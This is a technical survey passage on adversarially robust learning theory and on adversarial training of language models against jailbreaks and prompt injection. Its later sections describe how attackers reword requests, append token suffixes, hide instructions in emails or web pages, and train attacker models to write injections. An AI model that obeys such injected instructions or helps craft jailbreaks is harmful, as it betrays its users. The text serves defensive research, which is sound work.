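Most of these results belong to the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An algorithm PAC-learns a family of classifiers if, given enough random examples, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a classifier whose error is at most κ. The same number of examples must be enough for every data source that some classifier in the family labels perfectly. Robust PAC learning replaces the error with the robust risk, so it considers only data sources that some classifier in the family labels correctly under every transformation.

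The number of examples needed depends on the family's *VC dimension* v, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have v = 3, because they can split any three points that aren't on one line in all eight ways, but can never split four points in every way. Linear classifiers of inputs with d numbers have v = d + 1, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary PAC learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to v/κ.

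For large neural networks, v is so high that such bounds usually require more data than anyone has. The theorems help explain how the data and computation needed grow with A, but they do not predict how many images a real network needs.

### Boosting an ordinary learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, turn any ordinary PAC learner into a robust one. They use boosting, which trains many classifiers in turn and lets them vote:

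1. List every transformed copy of every training example with its original label, and give all the copies equal weight.
2. Draw a sample in which heavier copies are more likely to appear, and run the ordinary learner on it. Repeat this step if the resulting classifier mislabels more than a third of the total weight.
3. Reduce the weight of every copy that the new classifier labels correctly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then answer by majority vote.

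A short calculation shows why a few rounds are enough. Suppose step 3 halves the weight of each correctly labelled copy. At least two thirds of the total weight halves in every round, so the total shrinks to at most 2/3 of its previous value. If at least half of the classifiers mislabel some copy, its own weight halves in at most half of the rounds. One copy cannot weigh more than all the copies together, so with N copies of weight 1 at the start and T rounds,

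$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)^{T} \le N\Big(\frac{2}{3}\Big)^{T}, \qquad\text{which requires}\qquad T \le 17\ln N$$

After more rounds than this, the vote is correct on every copy. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the grid of 775 rotations and shifts, N is 38.75 million and 297 rounds are enough. Doubling the size of the grid adds only 12 rounds.

### Why the data need not grow

A vote that is correct on all the training copies could still fail on new examples. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues make sure that a program could rebuild the final classifier from a small number k of the m original training examples. If such a classifier is correct on every transformed copy of all m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

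$$R_A(h) \le \frac{k\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}$$

With k = 100, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the robust risk is at most 2.2%. The size of A does not appear in this formula or in the term φ of Wang and colleagues' bound.

The size of A could still matter through k, because a larger A needs more rounds of boosting and therefore more voters. To prevent this, the algorithm runs boosting until at least 5/9 of the classifiers are correct on every copy, then keeps a small random selection of them in which the correct answer still has a majority. The size of this selection depends on the family of classifiers but not on A.

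Each voter must also depend only on original examples. The algorithm therefore replaces the transformed copies in each sample by their originals, and runs a second boosting loop that fits all the transformed copies of those originals. Because one loop runs inside the other, the number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with the square of the logarithm:

$$\text{calls} \;\propto\; \big(\ln m + \ln|A|\big)^2 + \ln(1/\delta)$$

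Here |A| is the largest number of transformed copies that any example has.

The 2020 bound on the data does not depend on |A|, but it can depend heavily on the family of classifiers. The bound includes the *dual VC dimension*, which is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. The dual VC dimension is close to v for linear classifiers, but for some families it is nearly 2^(v+1), or about 2,000 when v is 10. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) removes this exponential growth by taking a vote among classifiers trained on random resamples of the data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, for any transformation set, robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of the data that ordinary learning needs, even if no classifier in the family is perfect.

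A larger set of transformations can make the problem easier. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that if the allowed transformations can turn any input into any other, every family of classifiers is easy to learn. A robust classifier must then give every input the same answer, and a single labelled example shows which answer is correct.

The 2026 theorem compares the two kinds of learning on their hardest data sources, so on a particular source, robust learning may still need much more data than ordinary learning. The theorem also does not apply to the usual practice of training a single network. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that for some families, no method that returns one member of the family can learn robustly, even if it finds every worst case in the training data. A vote avoids this problem because it does not have to belong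 to the family.

### How many calls are necessary

Some dependence on |A| is unavoidable if the program can only call an ordinary learner. In the proof of Montasser and colleagues, the ordinary learner corrects as few labels as its error limit permits. Suppose each example has a million transformed copies and the learner may be wrong on 10% of any sample. In their construction, each call leaves at least 5% of the remaining errors uncorrected. There are still 50,000 errors after the first call and about six after the fourth, so the program needs a fifth. In general, the number of calls is at least

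$$\frac{\ln|A|}{\ln(2/\kappa)}$$

The algorithm uses the square of the logarithm, so there is still a gap between the known method and this limit.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) also covers finite sets of corruptions. Montasser and colleagues interpret its 2019 version as a reduction to ordinary learning in which the data needed grow in proportion to |A| log |A|, and the number of calls to the ordinary learner grows in proportion to |A| log² |A|. Enlarging a set from 775 to 7,500 transformations would multiply the data by 13 and the calls by 17. For the same enlargement, the 2020 method needs no more data, and its calls increase by about 28% with 50,000 training images.

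It also works with any PAC learner, not just one that minimises the training error exactly, as the earlier method requires. But it assumes that some classifier in the family is correct under every transformation. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) drops this assumption and still uses only an ordinary learner, but it needs more data.

### Few calls do not mean little work

The first step of the algorithm writes out the whole set, and every boosting round checks the new classifier on every copy. For the grid of 775 transformations, even the single loop with 297 rounds takes 11.5 billion forward passes, more than the 7.75 billion needed to enumerate the grid in all 200 passes of adversarial training.

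The usual CIFAR-10 norm ball contains up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbations per image. By the same formula, the vote would need only about 148,000 rounds, but no computer could carry out the first step.

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that time and memory grow linearly with |A|, and suggest replacing the list with a sampler. For each example, the sampler would draw a transformed copy, favoring copies that more of the earlier classifiers mislabel. It would also have to compute the total weight of each example's copies, so that the program could choose among the examples. The program would no longer need the list, but it would have to search for the rare copies that still cause errors.

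Some problems may require a large amount of computation to learn robustly. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn describe one in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2019), which Montasser and colleagues cite. An efficient algorithm can solve it in the ordinary sense, but none can solve it robustly if certain assumptions about computational hardness hold. One such problem is enough to rule out an efficient general method for converting ordinary learning into robust learning, but it does not show that robust image classification is one of the hard cases.

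### An oracle that returns mistakes

In practice, a program usually has a search procedure instead of a list. Montasser and colleagues model this procedure as a *mistake oracle*, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns a transformed copy that the classifier mislabels or confirms that none exists. Adversarial training has the same form but uses PGD in place of the oracle.

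With an ordinary learner, the number of questions grows in proportion to |A|, even if the oracle is perfect. The proof uses two training examples with opposite labels and a large pool of other inputs. Half of these inputs are transformed copies of one example and half are transformed copies of the other, but the program is not told which are which. Each reply from the oracle settles the label of at most one input, and the learner corrects labels just as slowly.

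The dependence disappears with an *online learner*, which receives examples one at a time and updates after each mistake. It must have a limit M on the total number of mistakes it can make, whatever the examples and their order. The program goes through the training examples and asks the oracle about each one. If the oracle returns a mislabelled copy, the online learner updates on that copy. The program stops when the current classifier has passed enough examples in a row. The number of training examples, oracle calls and updates are each at most

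$$\frac{2M}{\kappa}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

For example, suppose a spam filter should flag a message if it contains any word from an unknown list, and the list is drawn from 100 candidate words. An online learner can start with all 100 words and, whenever it wrongly flags a message, delete every word in that message from its list. Each mistake removes at least one word, so M is 100. With κ and δ both 0.05, the program stops after the filter has passed 152 examples in a row, and needs at most about 30,400 examples. A filter with a robust risk above 5% would have only a 0.04% chance of passing 152 random examples.

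The limit on mistakes is a strong assumption. Classifiers that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold form a family with a VC dimension of only 1, but an opponent can always present the midpoint of the interval where the threshold might still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. With n possible thresholds, the learner makes about log₂ n mistakes, and if the threshold can be any real number, there is no limit. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, prove that a perfect oracle is enough to learn a family robustly for every transformation set only if the family has an online learner with a finite limit on its mistakes.

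Computers store numbers with finite precision, so in practice the number of mistakes always has a limit, but the limit can be useless. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(32,000,000) settings. A learner could make the prediction shared by most of the settings that fit the examples so far. Each mistake would then rule out at least half of those settings, so the learner would make at most 32 million mistakes, but nobody could run it because there are too many settings to check.

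The perfect oracle is just as hard to obtain. The 2021 study describes it as generally intractable, even for simple sets, and notes that PGD is not a perfect oracle. With an imperfect search, the study's guarantee covers only low error against future attacks by the same search, provided that search does not adapt over time. According to the study, there is no known formal guarantee that standard adversarial training withstands new perturbations from the set, or even those that PGD will choose on new examples.

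*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* has a similar limitation. It assumes a procedure that exactly minimises the worst-case error on any training sample, and leaves the search over transformations to that procedure.

### Random points around a linear classifier

In the boosting theorems, a program can choose which copies to train on. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) study the case where the program fixes the additional points in advance. They use linear classifiers and measure robustness by the *margin*, the straight-line distance from the decision boundary to the nearest original training point. They assume training may return any linear classifier that fits all the points, and ask how small its margin could be.

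At least d + 1 additional points are necessary to guarantee a margin above zero. The same number, placed correctly, can also guarantee the largest possible margin. In a plane, two points labelled "+" can go on the best line, with a third point labelled "−" between them. Points on the boundary count as correct, so the only line that fits all three is the one that passes through them. For CIFAR-10 images, 3,073 such points would be enough. However, placing the points requires already knowing the best boundary, so this method can't be used to find a good classifier.

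Real augmentation usually alters the training examples instead. Suppose each additional point is a training example plus a perturbation of length r in a random direction. With N additional points in total, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear classifier that fits all the data has a margin of no more than

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

This is because two random directions are nearly perpendicular when d is large. Each perturbation has length r but moves the point only slightly towards the boundary. The boundary can therefore slide most of the way to an original point before it touches one of the additional points.

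For d = 3,072, a million points and 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{27.6+6.0}{3072}} \approx 0.105\,r$$

A million random points therefore guarantee a margin of at most about 10% of the perturbation radius. Reaching half the radius would require 2 ln N + 6.0 = 3072/4, or about 3 × 10¹⁶⁵ points. A single perturbation of length r aimed straight at the boundary reaches the full distance r, but it constrains only the current boundary.

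Random augmentation needs far fewer points when the perturbations are much longer than the desired margin. Rajput and colleagues prove that about d² perturbations per example can then guarantee a constant fraction of the best margin. Suppose 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each form two classes that a linear classifier can separate. If the perturbations are ten times as long as the best margin, using 9.4 million per image guarantees 18% of that margin with 95% confidence, provided an unspecified constant in the theorem is not too large. That is 472 billion points in total, which is far too many in practice but far fewer than 10¹⁶⁵.

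Such long perturbations rarely cross the best boundary, because a typical one moves the point towards it by only 0.18 times the margin. But if they are too long, no linear classifier fits the augmented data. The right length also depends on the best margin, which is unknown before training.

Rajput and colleagues extend the results to nonlinear classifiers that give the same label to every point in the space between nearby examples of one class. If each added point must lie near some training example, any positive margin may require as many as d + 1 added points per example, which would be 154 million points for CIFAR-10. These results apply to augmentation with a fixed collection of points, and Rajput and colleagues leave adversarial training as an open problem.

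### When augmentation is not the best use of the data

Augmentation can also use training examples inefficiently when the goal is ordinary accuracy. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) study training on the full set of transformed copies, mostly for transformations that form a group. A set of transformations is a group if it includes the reverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in a row. The four quarter turns of an image form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, because two rotations of 20 degrees make one of 40.

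Augmentation can reduce the amount of data needed if some classifier in the family is correct on every transformed copy. For example, 1,000 upright images and their quarter turns make 4,000 versions, and a family of networks that can label them all independently has a VC dimension of 4,000 on these images. With augmentation, the label of one version determines the labels of the other three, so the data needed grow in proportion to 1,000 instead.

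But augmentation applies the invariance only to the training examples. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −100 to 100 except 0, and changing the sign preserves the correct label. Every classifier in the family answers "yes" to exactly 50 of the positive numbers and "no" to everything else. Since every classifier labels −7 "no", the correct answer for 7 must also be "no" whenever 7 occurs in the data, and the same argument applies to all the other numbers. A learner that applies the invariance to each new input never makes a mistake, even with no training examples. Augmentation has to return a member of the family, which answers "yes" to 50 numbers, and it needs many examples to learn which numbers should not be among those 50.

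In other cases, augmentation is worse than ordinary training. Shao and colleagues describe photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, with a transformation that swaps the background. The family contains only two classifiers, and both use only the background. One labels every bird on water a water bird and every bird on land a land bird, and the other does the opposite. Ordinary training needs only one photograph to choose the first, which is correct. Augmentation adds a copy of each photograph with the other background, which the correct classifier always mislabels. Both classifiers then get exactly half of the training data right, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. The program could avoid this by recording which photographs are original.

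This harm is only to ordinary accuracy. Both classifiers in the example have a robust risk of 100%, since each mislabels every bird on one of the two backgrounds. The example therefore shows that augmentation can do harm when the family of classifiers cannot learn the invariance. Shao and colleagues note that their guarantees for augmentation do not cover norm balls, which do not form a group. They leave the general case open.

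### Infinite sets and a small tolerance

Some infinite sets of transformations are no harder to learn than the identity transformation alone. Montasser and colleagues (2024) proved this for linear transformations, such as rotations and masks, when all the examples share the same transformation. Most neural networks begin with a linear layer, and a linear transformation followed by a linear layer is another linear layer. The family can therefore already produce any behaviour that transforming the input would produce, so its VC dimension does not increase. For other transformations, a finite set A increases the VC dimension from v to at most the order of v + ln|A|.

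These bounds again concern the amount of data, and they assume that a program can minimise the worst average error over all the shared transformations. If the program can only call an ordinary learner, it may fail on an infinite set. Suppose the only example is the number 5, labelled "no", and the transformations add any positive whole number. However many shifted numbers the program includes in training, the learner can return a threshold just above the largest of them, and the classifier will be wrong on every shifted number above that threshold.

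For finite sets, the study gives a method that works even when no classifier is correct under every transformation. In each of 8 ln|A|/κ² rounds, it increases the weight of the transformations with the highest errors and retrains. With 775 transformations and κ = 0.05, that is about 21,300 rounds.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) slightly relax the goal for norm balls with a separate perturbation for each example. The classifier's error under perturbations of size r only has to come close to the best achievable error under perturbations of size (1 + γ)r. With r = 8/255 and γ = 0.1, the larger size is 8.8/255.

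The tolerance makes a simple method provably work. It trains on randomly perturbed examples and smooths the resulting classifier's answers over nearby inputs, so it needs no search for the worst case. Without a tolerance, Ashtiani and colleagues show that this approach can fail. With one, the number of examples it needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{v\,(1+1/\gamma)^{O(D)}}{\kappa}$$

D is the *doubling dimension*, which means that about 2^D balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For CIFAR-10 images with p = ∞, D is 3,072. If the exponent were exactly D, the factor for γ = 0.1 would be 11³⁰⁷², or about 10³¹⁹⁹.

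Ashtiani and colleagues also give a more complicated algorithm whose data requirement grows only linearly with v and D. At the time, every known bound without a tolerance was exponential in v. The 2026 results remove that exponential growth, so a tolerance is no longer needed to keep the amount of data small. A tolerance can still help avoid an exact search, but the simple method's guarantee then requires impossibly many examples, even for images of modest size.

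## How are language models trained against prompts that cannot be listed?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker may still get an answer by rewording the request or adding text to it. Such a prompt is called a *jailbreak*. Adversarial training against jailbreaks follows the usual procedure of searching for the wording on which the model does worst, then training the model on it.

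### A safe answer to the worst prompt

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a standard version of the objective, which dates from 2024. It uses two datasets. In the first, each harmful request x comes with a safe response y⁺ and a harmful response y⁻. The second contains ordinary instructions u with good answers v. Written for a transformation set A, training solves

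$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid a^*(x)) - \log\big(1-p_\theta(y^-\mid a^*(x))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives a response to a prompt, and a* is the member of A that makes the harmful response y⁻ most probable. The last term keeps the model useful. Without it, a model that refused every request could have a very low loss.

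The search looks for prompts that make the model give one particular harmful response, rather than maximising the training loss itself. It can therefore miss a prompt that makes the model give the same information in other words.

Suppose A lets an attacker add 20 tokens of any kind to a request, from a vocabulary of 128,000. The number of possible additions is

$$128{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{102}$$

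This is far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbations in the CIFAR-10 norm ball, yet text is harder to search. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps. There is nothing between one token and the next, so the gradient usually points to a place that matches no token, and the program has to run the model on each real replacement it tries.

According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the fastest gradient-based searches over text take about one minute of graphics-processor (GPU) time per example, so searching once for each of its 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the computation needed to train a text classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training with a search over tokens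 took 3,750 trillion operations per step, even though it reused earlier attacks, compared with 185 trillion for a search over vectors.

### Replacing text with vectors

The cheaper method, *continuous adversarial training*, relies on the first thing a language model does with a prompt, which is to replace every token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The program searches among these vectors instead of among texts:

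1. Take a harmful request and look up the embedding of each of its tokens.
2. Add a perturbation to each embedding, with a length of at most ε.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and use PGD to change the perturbations so that the harmful response becomes more probable.
4. Update the parameters to make the safe response more probable than the harmful one on the perturbed embeddings.
5. Train on ordinary instructions as well, without perturbations.

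If e(x) denotes the embeddings of the request and δ* the perturbation found in step 3, the loss is

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y^-\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

where α sets the weight of the safety examples.

The substitution changes the transformation set. Nearly every point in the ball matches no text, so nobody could enter it as a prompt. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and ε is 0.05, the ball around a token contains no other token. The perturbation also keeps the number of tokens the same and moves each one only slightly, so the ball doesn't contain a request with 20 extra tokens or a complete rewording. The highest loss in the ball is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the highest loss over real prompts.

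### Why training on vectors can still help

Fu and Wang prove a result for a *linear transformer*, a much simpler relative of the networks in language models, with an embedding matrix W that converts each input to a vector. Its prompt consists of N worked examples, each with an input and an output, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. The outputs come from a linear rule that differs from prompt to prompt.

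During training, an adversary moves each embedded example by up to ε. In testing, it instead moves the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ. The expected squared error in testing is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + \text{a constant}$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. For given singular values, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on the error in testing. Perturbing vectors can thus protect against changes to the inputs that produce them.

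The limit on the size of changes during testing is less restrictive than it looks. If each token is written as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing one token with another is a change of length √2, however different their meanings. But the theorem assumes that inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, and these lists are not. It also applies to a model trained on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse.

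The formula for the trained model's prediction suggests that the protection comes from shrinking the predictions. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, W equal to 1 and many examples, the model predicts the correct answer divided by 1 + ε². At ε = 1, an altered example has half its former effect, but the prediction is also half of what it should be. At ε = 3, both shrink to a tenth. The constant in the bound allows for this error, so a large ε can make the model robust but too inaccurate to be useful.

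Fu and Wang found a similar trade-off in real language models. They trained six models with ε = 0.05 and tested them on 100 harmful requests with six kinds of jailbreak. To measure usefulness, they had another model compare the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of the older Davinci003. The table gives the average success rate of the six jailbreaks and the share of comparisons each trained model won. "Regularised" is a variant, derived from the theory by Fu and Wang, that penalises differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix.

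| Model | Jailbreak success: original | Continuous | Regularised | Comparisons won: original | Continuous | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
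| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training made every model much harder to jailbreak, including by the two methods that rewrite the whole request. It therefore protects against some prompts far outside the ball. It also made the models less useful, with drops ranging from 14 points for Qwen to 75 for Mistral.

The regularised version kept Vicuna much more useful and made Llama 2 more robust, but it made Llama 3.1 less useful. These runs also gave the safety examples a weight α of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which alone could explain some of the differences. When Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength on two models, the results showed no clear trend. They kept ε fixed in these comparisons, so the table does not test the theorem's main prediction either.

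### Giving hard prompts more weight

Continuous training searches for the worst perturbation of each request, but then takes a plain average over the requests. A few requests with a very high loss may have little influence on that average. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced in May 2026, leaves the search alone and changes the average. In a batch of requests with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, request i gets the weight

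$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/t}}$$

Suppose three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. With t = 10, the fourth gets 29% of the weight, close to an equal share. With t = 1 it gets 71%, and as t approaches zero it gets nearly all of it. The formula gives the weights that maximise the batch's weighted average loss while staying within a set distance of equal weights.

The choice of t strongly affects robustness. On Mistral 7B, four kinds of attack succeeded on average 44% of the time without reweighting, 21% when the program recalculated t for every batch, and 54% in a run with a fixed t. Letting the weights become too unequal also made the model less robust, perhaps because training then concentrated on a few requests.

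The next table shows the version that recalculates t. CAT is the continuous method described above. CAPO is a related method that keeps the model from changing too much by comparing it with its original version instead of using ordinary instructions.

| Model and method | Attack success | With WARDEN | Harmless queries passed | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
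| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest gain is on Mistral with CAPO, where attack success halved and the model stayed useful. On Zephyr with CAPO, attacks succeeded about half as often, but the model passed only 19 of 40 harmless queries, down from 39. A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks, so this result is weak evidence of better judgement. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the small differences mean little. The improvement on Zephyr with CAT comes almost entirely from one request under each of two kinds of attack. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues note that reweighting known attacks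 gives no guarantee against very different ones.

### Training a small correction

Searching among vectors takes less computation than searching among texts, but it still takes most of the computation in training. *Latent adversarial training* perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings, and He and colleagues estimated that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of its computation. In July 2026 they proposed two ways to reduce this. Their experiments used models adapted to classify texts, so they measured wrong classifications rather than harmful answers.

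The first saving is to freeze the network and train only a small correction to one layer. If h is a vector of d numbers in that layer, the correction changes it to

$$h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R selects a few directions in the d-dimensional space. The formula replaces the part of h along those directions with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The correction has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the network.

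These classifiers compute their answer from the last token, but the correction has to cover earlier tokens too, because later layers mix in information from them. In a test on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a search over added text fooled the classifier 61% of the time when the correction covered one token and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20.

The second way to reduce computation is to search for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the network, then apply it to the full one. He and colleagues made the copy by removing the quarter of the units in certain layers that had the least influence on the loss, measured by each unit's activity multiplied by its gradient. This raised attack success from 26% to 33%. Removing half of the units raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, almost the same as with no defence. A perturbation that harms the copy may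 not harm the full network, which then learns little from it.

The table compares the combined method with full latent adversarial training on film reviews. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step.

| Classifier | Attack success, full | Attack success, low-rank | Computation, full | Computation, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 15% | 167 | 140 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10% | 26% | 66 | 39 |
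| Pythia 1.4B | 14% | 33% | 29 | 20 |

The saving averages 29.6% but is only 16% on the largest model, where attacks succeed seven times as often. Peak memory falls by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to someone with limited hardware. On Qwen, randomly chosen tokens fooled the low-rank classifier 38% of the time, more often than the gradient-guided search did. Testing with the gradient-guided search alone would have overstated this classifier's robustness.

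### Continuous training against fixed text

Chen and colleagues tried continuous training for a different problem, *prompt injection*. An AI agent often reads documents, emails or web pages that its user did not write, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. The agent should carry out the user's task as if those instructions were absent.

In this case, the transformation adds an instruction to the untrusted text, and the correct response stays the same. The baseline was Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains on injected instructions written with fixed templates. For the continuous variants, Chen and colleagues inserted ten vectors into each training example, in one of three places, and adjusted them with five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injected instruction. They tested all the variants on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning, and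 GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Injections followed | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random places, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random places, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of the injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
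| End of the injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

More search steps made the model more resistant but less capable, and no variant did better than fixed text, so Chen and colleagues dropped the continuous approach.

The comparison does not show that continuous training is weaker against a determined attacker. It tested only six fixed constructions and used no search, which favours a model trained on fixed templates. The fixed-text model has the same scores as the Meta-SecAlign model in the main experiments, where searches that adapt to the model succeeded against it 85% to 95% of the time. Nobody ran those searches on the continuous variants in this comparison. The variants also inserted new vectors instead of perturbing the existing ones, and their training loss had no separate term for ordinary instructions, which may have contributed to the drop in ability.

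### Training on text found by a search

Chen and colleagues' October 2026 method searches real text during training. For each example, one language model proposes injected instructions, the model in training responds, and a third model scores how far the response follows them. After 30 rounds of eight proposals, the program trains the model on the highest-scoring proposal. This resembles worst-of-k with k = 240, except that later proposals build on the scores of earlier ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 320 for a gradient-based search of every example. The 288 GPU-hours exclude the computation for the other two models, which ran on Google's servers.

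They also changed the loss. Let p₀ be the original model, x the clean prompt and a(x) the prompt with the injection. The response y⁺ carries out the user's task, and y⁻ follows the injected instruction. The SecPO loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), with

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid a(x))}{p_\theta(y^-\mid a(x))} - \log\frac{p_0(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The standard loss, DPO, has a(x) in place of x in the second fraction, so it compares the trained model with an original model that already follows injections. SecPO compares the trained model with the original's behaviour when there is no injection, which is how a perfectly robust model would behave.

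An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Model and prompt | Log-probability of y⁺ | Log-probability of y⁻ | Preference for y⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training, with injection | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| Original model, with injection | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Original model, clean prompt | −20 | −120 | 100 |

With β = 0.1, DPO gives m = 0.1 × (20 + 40) = 6, and SecPO gives m = 0.1 × (20 − 100) = −8. The size of the training step is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.002 for DPO and almost 1 for SecPO, so DPO barely trains on the example while SecPO keeps training on it. For a single example, both losses push the parameters in the same direction. Like WARDEN, SecPO changes how much each example counts.

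Chen and colleagues tested the models with three searches not used in training. Two could try up to 800 injections per example. The third had ten tries and used an attacker model trained separately against each defended model. The table shows the share of 1,024 test examples on which at least one try succeeded.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | First search | Second search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
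| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Searched text, DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Searched text, SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 46.9% before training and 47.5% after, so the robustness did not come from a general loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues also reused the injections found for Llama to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with no new search. This is ordinary data augmentation with unusually hard examples, and it took 56 GPU-hours. The three searches then succeeded on 13.3%, 12.5% and 1.8% of the examples, compared with at least 90% after training on fixed text. In 80 agent tasks, where the model used tools such as email, an 800-try search succeeded 7 times, compared with 63 times after training on fixed text.

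With only 80 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. The method also assumes that someone tells the model which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues left the study of models that reason before answering to later work.

### Attacks written by a trained model

OpenAI trained the attacker as well. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a language model that learns to write prompt injections by practising against other models, which learn to resist them at the same time. Each round has the following form:

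1. The program picks a task and a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result or one file.
2. The attacker tests drafts on a defending model and submits one.
3. A check rejects attacks that break the rules, and the attacker then gets no reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both then update their parameters.

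The check in step 3 enforces the limits of the transformation set. Without it, the attacker could earn rewards with changes that no real attacker could make. Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow range of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. The training run took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker kept learning than when it was a fixed model, even if the fixed model could test its drafts. This supports searching for new attacks as the defender changes, as in adversarial training of image classifiers.

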